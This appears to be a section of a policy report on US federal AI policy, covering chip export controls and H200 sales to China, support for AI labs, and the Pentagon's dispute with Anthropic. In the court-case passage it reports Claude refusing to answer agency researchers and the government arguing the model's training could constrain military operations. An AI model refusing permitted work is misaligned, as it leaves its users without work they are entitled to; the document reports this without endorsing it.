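Vaintrob recommends hiring technical staff, funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology properly and testing AI before agencies use it for high-stakes work. Federal practice only partly matches these recommendations. Job advertisements for AI specialists have fallen, and the administration proposed cutting the institute's budget. The rules require testing, but agencies' accounts of it often have gaps. The three memoranda justify adoption mainly as a way to improve services, cut costs and strengthen American competitiveness. They don't direct agencies to plan for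 systems far more capable than today's.

Vaintrob also warns that adoption could backfire by making the government dependent on the companies it should be overseeing. That risk is already visible. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details, and America.gov depends on two companies' models. Her forecast that the government would fall further behind private firms has held up less well for chatbots, given the growth of GenAI.mil. It may still hold for deeper changes to how agencies work, which are harder than handing out accounts.

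A government that adopted AI mainly to prepare for AGI would probably start with the offices that would have to deal with AGI first, such as those that test frontier models or license chip exports. Both are in the Commerce Department, whose AI contracts could pay out $197 million, about 0.2% of the Pentagon's total. Some of the $197 million may go to Commerce's other work, such as weather forecasting or the census.

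## Chip export controls and the sale of American AI abroad

Federal agencies can adopt AI at home without giving up much. Selling advanced chips to China involves a harder tradeoff, because the sales earn money for American companies but also help a rival train better models. Chip export rules therefore come closer than most federal AI policy to showing what the government would sacrifice to stay ahead and how soon it expects its lead to matter.

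### When selling pays

Suppose an official has to decide whether to let Nvidia sell a batch of advanced chips to Chinese companies. If AI stays about as useful as it is now, the sale is mostly a commercial question. If AI becomes decisive, meaning so capable that the country ahead gains a lasting advantage, the chips could cost America far more than they earned. As an illustration, which no agency is known to use, selling pays when

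G > p × L

Here G is the commercial gain from selling, p is the probability that decisive AI arrives while the chips still work, and L is what the country would then lose by having a smaller lead.

An example might use a gain of $50 billion and an invented loss of $1 trillion. The gain is about the size of a real forecast by the investment bank Jefferies, which thought the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad might cut Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

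| | Official who thinks AGI is far off | Official who expects it by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of decisive AI while the chips work | 2% | 50% |
| Expected loss | $20 billion | $500 billion |
| Commercial gain | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Better choice | Sell | Refuse |

The two officials disagree only about p, and the choice changes at p = 5%. A chip sold in 2025 might work for five years, so the second official's estimate is close to Ben Buchanan's forecast that transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade.

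A refusal to sell doesn't prove that an official expects decisive AI, because the inequality leaves out losses that could occur even without decisive AI. Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, said in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that both governments consider the technology foundational to military superiority. Someone who agreed with him might refuse to sell even if p were zero. A decision to sell is more informative, because it suggests that the official doubts decisive AI is close or thinks these particular chips hardly affect the lead.

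The gain can also be smaller than the value of the sales. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the rental rule would not reduce the company's total revenue, because demand for its newest chips already exceeded supply. If she is right, Washington can refuse Chinese buyers at little immediate cost, so the refusal is weak evidence of its priorities.

### The largest possible lead

For years American policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in key technologies. Jake Sullivan abandoned that approach in September 2022, at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project. He said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* reprints the passage.

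The Commerce Department followed in October with controls on advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. The administration wanted to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023). Earlier rules had mainly blocked exports that were likely to have a military use or would erode an American advantage in technologies the military might need.

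Sullivan's aim is almost purely frontier leadership, since a lead has no end point. It is harder to interpret as a bet on AGI. Sullivan (2022), *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, came before ChatGPT and grouped AI with microelectronics and quantum information systems as one of three families of important technologies, alongside biotechnology and clean energy. By January 2025, however, Biden officials were telling Axios privately that the controls were meant to keep China from reaching AGI first. Their reasons may have changed while the basic policy stayed the same.

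On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have extended licence requirements for advanced chips to most countries. It also added controls on the weights of closed models, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the framework's targets as frontier models and the computing power to create them.

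This export measure comes closest of all to what the second official in the table would want. It would have put at risk sales to friendly countries, where the ordinary military argument for controls is weakest. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025) states the measure's purpose as cultivating secure ecosystems for the "responsible diffusion and use of AI", which is closer to controlled adoption than to a race for AGI.

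Companies had 120 days to comply with the rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Chip companies and allied governments had protested the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department promised a replacement, which took a year and a half.

### Selling the H200 to China

The administration changed course on China too. In 2025 it blocked and then reopened sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That December, after meeting the Chinese president Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could also sell its much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and Trump never agreed to sell the generation in between, Blackwell, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite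 US approval* reports.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption that it would deny such licences with a case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- Sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home.
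- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States.
- The government would collect a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He justified the sales by their benefit to industry and treated national security as a limit. An official who expected decisive AI within the chips' working life would probably not have let China buy half as many chips as American customers bought. The best defence of the decision is that older chips do little to narrow the American lead, which makes L small.

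Reports on the licensing process suggest that Commerce was keen for the sales to go ahead. Three people with knowledge of the process said Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). According to a House committee's summary, Nvidia's top lawyer testified that the department had shared its draft conditions with the company, which asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026). It is unclear whether the department adopted any suggested changes.

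On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made the licensing records public. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

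All four companies are now on the Pentagon's list of firms it accuses of helping China's military. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called it "astonishing" that such companies could buy more than 30% of the chips, Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reported. His percentage is right for the current list, but only Tencent was on it when the department approved the licences, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent's share was 17%, which is still a lot for a policy meant to protect a military lead.

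Nvidia and AMD had shipped none of the chips to China by May, and deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to Chinese customers. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

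At that quarter's rate, sales would bring in about $10 billion a year, which gives a rough idea of what the policy was worth. If decisive AI would mean a $1 trillion loss, the revenue would exceed the expected loss only if decisive AI were less than 1% likely. If older chips put only $100 billion at risk, the threshold would rise to 10%. The administration has not published an estimate of the loss or the likelihood, so the decision is consistent with either doubt about AGI or a belief that the H200 is too old to matter.

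### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use restricted chips by renting computing time on them. A 2023 rule prohibited exporting the chips to other countries for companies headquartered in China, but it did not clearly cover rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and that data centers there served Chinese customers.

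The replacement for the diffusion rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or about 20 other countries. The limit is roughly the maximum output of 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. An operator that already exceeds it has 90 days to get a licence.

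Commerce also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only certain preapproved companies are exempt. The rule removes Biden's control on model weights.

The new limit is hard to reconcile with the H200 approvals. Supplying a data center in Malaysia that rents 800 H200s to Chinese companies now requires a licence from the same department that let Tencent buy 150,000 of them. One explanation is that government agencies disagree. When the bureau released the rule, it said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording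 as a sign of a split between agencies. Different departments may be using different values of p and L in the inequality.

The official reasons for the rule do not mention AGI. Officials wrote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that they wanted to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models. They listed weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. They exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because those don't pose the same threat. These reasons would all apply even if AI stopped improving, although limiting training matters more if better models are coming.

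The rule may not survive in its present form. The bureau previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and it supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access. A data center operator could cite both in court to challenge the rule.

### Market share as a way to win

The Commerce Department also promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology" in its Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the new limits, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The department's main tool for this is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered on the day the AI Action Plan came out.

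Under the programme, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-center equipment, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers. The government chooses which packages to support and can help with financing and diplomacy. A foreign health ministry could get a working AI system from one supplier instead of assembling chips, a model and software itself. As of August 2026, the Commerce Department had not publicly named any package it had chosen.

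David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who both dismissed talk of imminent AGI in 2025, supplied the rationale for this policy. They measure success in the AI race by market share, so in their view the winner will be the country whose chips and models most of the world uses. Developers who build their tools around American chips have a reason to keep buying them, so each sale makes the next one easier. This argument is sensible, since technical standards have often spread this way.

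Chip market share is a limited measure of who leads in AI capability, because it counts sales regardless of how buyers use the chips. A chip in a Brazilian hospital and a chip in a Tencent training cluster add equally to Nvidia's market share, but only the second is likely to help a Chinese laboratory close the gap. Market share in chips and in models can move in opposite directions. If Chinese companies train better models on American chips and then give the models away, American chipmakers gain customers while American laboratories lose them. An official who expected AGI soon would care much more about the laboratories' losses.

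Felt and Pan treat restricting chips and promoting American AI abroad as two parts of one strategy. That works as long as the rivals and the customers are different countries. The new rule puts licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, the sort of large, growing markets an export programme would want to reach. Officials also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. A government deciding between American and Chinese suppliers might reasonably see that as a reason not to choose the American one.

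### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales also argue that selling protects the American lead. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described an early version of this reasoning in October 2022. Chinese chip designers could not win customers because their products were worse than Nvidia's, and could not improve them without customers. Banning American chip sales to China would give them those customers and the money to catch up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told House members in December 2026 that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* presents this as the strongest argument against tighter controls.

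If the argument is right, refusing to sell chips could add little to the American lead, or even shrink it over time. Even an official who believed in AGI could then favour sales.

One good answer from critics is that extra orders help Huawei much less if it cannot fill them. Allen told NPR that American restrictions have limited China's access to the specialised equipment needed to manufacture advanced chips, which makes the chips hard to reproduce in China.

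The second is that Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to push Chinese companies toward domestic processors. Several large Chinese internet companies each got about 10,000 H200s, while hundreds of thousands waited in Hong Kong. However many American chips Washington allowed, China could take as many as it found useful and still protect Huawei's market. Selling chips to make China dependent on them works only if the Chinese government is willing to accept that dependence, and it mostly has not been.

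The critics' case is weaker in the long term because Chinese companies may eventually build the equipment they lack. The argument for selling therefore depends partly on AGI being distant.

Smuggling complicates both sides' arguments. Allen said that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China, including military AI research organisations. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them, though he accepted that some had ended up in China. If many chips get through, a ban protects less of the lead than its supporters assume, but this is also a reason to enforce it better. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling, on its trade blacklist with six other firms.

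### The chip bills in the defense act

Congress may soon write parts of this policy into law. Three chip bills are set to go into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the defense policy law that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes their main provisions.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would bear most of the cost |
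|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern; limit Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips abroad | Nvidia and AMD |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Chipmakers and foreign data centers |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, then apply American controls abroad | Equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan |

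Reports differ on how long the AI Overwatch Act's ban would last. Eastland gives a minimum of 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described the ban in the version circulating in November as permanent. According to the Business Times, the bill would also treat chip sales more like arms sales, so that Congress could block licences. The bill would matter most under a president who wanted to sell better chips, since Trump already opposes selling Blackwell to China and the H200 falls below the bill's threshold.

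Negotiators softened the Match Act, which would now require companies such as ASML to get American permission to maintain restricted machines already in China. An earlier draft would have banned that maintenance. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so allied companies would bear much of the cost of keeping America's lead.

The Gain AI Act, a bill by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have come closer to sacrificing chip sales to China for AI development at home. It would have required manufacturers to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China, which would have mattered most when chips were scarce. Lawmakers removed it from the previous year's defense act after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support. Even this bill would have given priority to any American buyer, including a company that wanted chips to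 run a shopping website.

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed to include the three bills in the defense act. People familiar with the talks expected the act's text within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, but the bills had already made it through the stage when the White House usually lobbies for final changes.

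## Federal support for private AI labs

A government can pursue a goal by paying private firms to reach it, without running the research itself. In July 2020 the first Trump administration agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid vaccine, payable only if regulators cleared the vaccine and the companies delivered it. Washington could have an AGI strategy of the same kind, since OpenAI is already trying to build AGI and several rivals have similar goals. Whether it has one depends on what the labs receive and what the government asks for in return.

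### Permits, land and power

On the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), to speed up the building of large data centers. A data center falls under the order if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new electricity supply for AI work. It then qualifies for help if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet departments designates it. Chip factories, power plants and transmission lines that serve data centers can qualify too.

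Qualifying projects get several kinds of help:

- Agencies look for environmental exemptions that already exist and create new ones. They also presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review, so a $4.9 billion loan toward a $10 billion data center would not normally require one.
- A federal council can list a project on a public dashboard, with a schedule for expedited review.
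- Agencies consult on endangered species once for common kinds of construction over the next ten years, which should save time at individual sites.
- The Interior and Energy Departments offer sites on federal land, and the Pentagon can lease land on military bases through competitive bidding.

None of this costs the Treasury much. Agencies spend staff time, and companies pay to lease federal land. A site's noise, pollution and water use may get less scrutiny, which could affect people who live nearby. New power lines cost a lot more, and depending on state rules, a utility's other customers may have to pay part of that cost.

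Trump also told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative that could offer loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) lists this financing first, but the executive order sets no amount and makes everything subject to available appropriations.

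Companies do not have to build frontier models to get this support. The order treats training and running models the same way, so a data center running a phone company's customer-service chatbot would qualify on the same terms as one training the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Biden's data-center order, which Trump revoked in the same document, had sought federal sites specifically for frontier data centers. On this point, Trump moved federal policy away from an AGI strategy.

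### Stargate, tariffs and taxes

Trump presented Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX planned to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion. The government contributed no money, though Trump offered to use emergency powers to help with electricity.

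Altman said the project would mean AGI was built in America, and OpenAI ended its announcement with the hope of developing AGI for humanity. Trump spoke mainly about jobs and keeping the technology in the country despite competition from China. The company and the president could support the project for different reasons. Trump's endorsement probably had some financial value, because lenders might expect the government to remove obstacles for a project he had launched himself.

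Tariffs and taxes are less visible but affect the cost of every data center. When Trump imposed broad tariffs in April 2025, he exempted computers, servers and most chips within days. The 25% tariff he put on certain advanced chips in January 2026 exempts chips for American data centers. The tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it.

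For example, a company that buys $10 billion of imported AI servers would pay $2.5 billion under a 25% tariff on the whole purchase. The tax deduction saves the company $2.1 billion at the 21% corporate rate, all at once instead of over about six years. If the company can earn 8% a year on its money, getting the deduction early is worth around $260 million.

The deduction goes to whoever buys the hardware, so a supermarket chain replacing its servers gets it on the same terms as an AI lab. A lab with no taxable profit gets no immediate benefit, so profitable cloud companies probably gain more than OpenAI does.

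### The attempt to override state AI laws

AI companies complain that they could face different rules in every state. Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 tax bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, asked the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force took over the earlier task force's work in October 2026.

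Trump's order gives the labs no money and cannot cancel state laws, which only a court or Congress can do. If the order succeeds, the people those laws were meant to protect will be worse off.

The benefits would again spread well beyond frontier developers. The state law that Trump criticised by name, Colorado's from 2024, covers ordinary software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. A landlord who screens tenants with a simple scoring program would welcome its repeal as much as OpenAI would. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, by contrast, applies only to companies that train very large models.

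| Support | Who bears the cost | Amount | Depends on building frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Agencies, and people near the sites | No set sum | No |
| Federal land | The company, as tenant | Set by each lease | No |
| Stargate | Private investors | $500 billion planned | Yes, by OpenAI's choice |
| Tariff exemptions | The Treasury, in lost revenue | Up to $2.5 billion on the example purchase | No |
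| Immediate tax deduction | The Treasury, mostly through delayed revenue | About $260 million on the example purchase | No |
| Override of state laws | People the laws protect; states that lose funds | No payment to labs | Only for some laws |

### The backstop that Sacks refused

The question of direct support came up in public on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted financing from banks, private equity and perhaps the government. She mentioned a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make it easier to borrow money for chips. By Altman's count, OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years.

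A federal loan guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if the borrower repays the loan. If OpenAI borrowed $10 billion with a guarantee, lenders would charge less interest because the Treasury would repay them if OpenAI couldn't. A rate three percentage points lower would save the company $300 million a year. But if OpenAI failed, taxpayers could owe up to $10 billion, and the chips the government recovered might be several years out of date.

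Friar soon withdrew the remark and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sacks, then the AI czar, wrote the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for chip factories. Days earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers.

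Sacks refused only to take on a laboratory's losses. In the same post, he repeated that the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier.

Sacks refused because he was content for any one laboratory to fail as long as the industry survived. That reasoning fits a policy of frontier leadership. It could also fit a policy aimed at AGI, since the remaining laboratories would carry on. However, an official who believed that a few months' delay might decide who reached AGI first would probably have hesitated before promising to let the largest project collapse.

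### Stakes and loans since

The government has meanwhile become an investor in other industries. By late October 2026, it had announced 43 deals for stock, or warrants that may become stock, with companies receiving around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, which cites the Council on Foreign Relations. Fourteen deals were in semiconductors, nine in quantum computing and at least 16 in metals, minerals and other natural resources. Some deals include loans, such as $620 million for the magnet maker Vulcan Elements.

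Intel is the largest holding in the Trump administration's portfolio of company stakes. The government bought about 10% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion in August 2025, mostly with $5.7 billion of unused grants under the CHIPS Act, according to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026). The stake was worth as much as $61 billion before Intel's share price fell, reducing it to roughly $41 billion. The government has no seat on Intel's board.

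Neither account mentions a stake in a company that trains frontier models. The closest deals include one with Extropic, which designs a new type of AI chip, and one with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman has invested. The federal government has also lent money to the labs' suppliers. In November 2025, the month of the backstop dispute, the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's power.

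Trump has repeatedly raised the idea of the government owning part of the AI labs. In June 2026 he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies it might take stakes in, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. The next month, Altman floated a plan for the leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

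CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Trump later told TIME "I might" when asked about stakes in the two companies. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was then seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, more than twice what the government had put into its whole portfolio. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not held talks about a government stake.

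Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 16 September that he hoped the government would not take ownership of AI companies, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. "We don't want government to get in the middle," he said. However, he had spent the previous winter trying to make an AI company change its terms.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

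The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot service. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic won one of the Pentagon's four frontier AI contracts. That autumn, the department asked to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

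Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

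On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in a meeting with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without its usage restrictions. The two threats seem contradictory, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

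Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, also sell to the military. If the Pentagon had enforced the ban literally, it could have cut a leading laboratory off from the computers it uses to train its models.

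Officials still wanted the technology. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April the company briefed agencies on Mythos, its model for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and White House officials discussed working together on it. The military also used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

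Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Its supporters in the Washington case included Dean Ball, who had drafted most of the AI Action Plan, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting personally, according to the filings listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explain why the appeals court could reach the opposite result from the California judge without rejecting the judge's reading of the other law.

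| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defense purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Claude was a danger | No more than any other AI model whose workings are opaque | Yes, because its training could constrain military operations |
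| Result | Broad ban unlawful, with a permanent injunction | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its supply chain |

The courts also weighed some of the same incidents differently. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. In the California order, Judge Rita Lin described a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and found no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. The majority also cited Anthropic's objection to a possible operation. Lin noted that Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon, before the ban, that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in the operation the government raised in her case.

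The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. The California injunction still protects the company's other business. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

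Anthropic went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out uses such as weapons development.

The dispute was over how the military could use a model that Anthropic had already built. Even the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act was about making the company hand over existing software on different terms. Hegseth never asked Anthropic to train something more capable. This is what one would expect from a government that cares most about adoption, in this case by the armed forces.

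Someone who thinks AGI is close could interpret the dispute differently. If AI is about to become the decisive military technology, a state might want to establish early that no company can limit its use. Amodei, who worries about AI-enabled totalitarianism, takes that possibility seriously. But Hegseth's stated reasons were about commanders' authority over their current tools. He was also willing to lose access to one of the best models to make his point, and he told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

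### An AGI strategy by proxy?

The argument that federal support amounts to an AGI strategy starts with the fact that officials know OpenAI is pursuing AGI. The company's charter commits it to that goal, and Altman repeated the goal while standing beside the president. Labs need electricity, chips, building permits and freedom from conflicting rules, and the administration has tried to make all of these easier to get. Officials describe AI development as a race that America must win. Private companies already spend far more than Congress would appropriate, so removing obstacles may be the most useful help the government can give them. The government would also have a political reason not to state the goal, since many voters distrust AI.

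All of that is consistent with an AGI aim, but a government can help a company without sharing its ambitions. A state that gives a film studio a tax credit wants the jobs, whether or not the studio wins the Oscar it hopes for.

If OpenAI abandoned AGI but kept using its data centers to sell the chatbots it has now, it would lose none of its permits, tariff exemptions or tax deductions, and officials would have no legal ground to object. Officials ask how much electricity a data center needs and how much its owner will invest, but they set no goals for what the models should be able to do and have no say in what a company trains there.

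The treatment of Anthropic also counts against the proxy theory, though less than it first seems to. The Pentagon did not take away the company's tax deductions or permits, and other agencies stayed interested in Mythos. But Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors does count strongly against the theory. In the court record, Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and the government did not rebut this. A government that mainly wanted AGI built quickly in America would have had to think hard before risking one of its best chances over contract terms.

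### What analysts make of it

Jan Krikke, who writes about China's use of AI, argues in Asia Times that Washington organises its strategy around an AGI it cannot define, while China puts AI into factories, logistics and schools. He warns that the United States could produce the world's best models and still fall behind in using them. His account fits some of the laboratories better than it fits the government. The AI Action Plan already emphasises the measures he recommends instead, such as faster adoption, more energy and computing capacity, and worker training. Federal support for data centers does not distinguish between frontier training and ordinary use.

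Krikke's claim that resources are concentrating in a handful of private laboratories is better supported. Government support helps these laboratories grow, but investors choose to concentrate resources there. He also overstates the contrast between the United States and China, since China has research institutes whose stated goal is AGI.

The AI Now Institute argues that the race to AGI is largely a story that benefits the companies telling it. OpenAI's request for a wider tax credit supports this, because the company justified the request partly by competition with China. But the story has had limited success in Washington. It seems to help companies get support that costs the government little, such as permits. Sacks refused the guarantee that would have shifted real risk to taxpayers. Anthropic, whose chief executive has also urged America to win the AI race, ended up on a blacklist that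 lawmakers had designed for foreign saboteurs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts a government AGI project, which implies that the state will control the laboratories. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the best evidence for this so far, because it shows that officials will consider compelling a laboratory to serve the military. Trump's interest in shares is also evidence, although a minority stake without board seats would fall far short of control.

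The rest of the evidence goes against Aschenbrenner. The Pentagon never carried out the threat, and when Anthropic did not give in, the department gave up the product instead of seizing it. Michael, who led the negotiations, opposes nationalising AI companies or owning part of them. Judge Lin confirmed that the government may choose its own supplier but not punish a company for its views, which limits one way of pressuring a laboratory. A war or a much more capable model could still change the politics quickly.

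### What would show intent

The Pfizer contract gives some idea of what support for an AGI goal would look like. The government specified the product, had a regulator judge whether it worked, and paid for results. For AGI, the government might reserve federal land or scarce electricity for companies that agreed to train general-purpose models above a certain scale. It might also release money in stages, as independent testers confirmed that a system could do more kinds of human work.

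The government already attaches conditions when it buys AI. Hegseth insisted that laboratories allow every lawful use of their models, and civilian agencies require chatbots to be politically neutral. Officials are therefore able and willing to make demands of the laboratories, but they have not demanded progress toward AGI.

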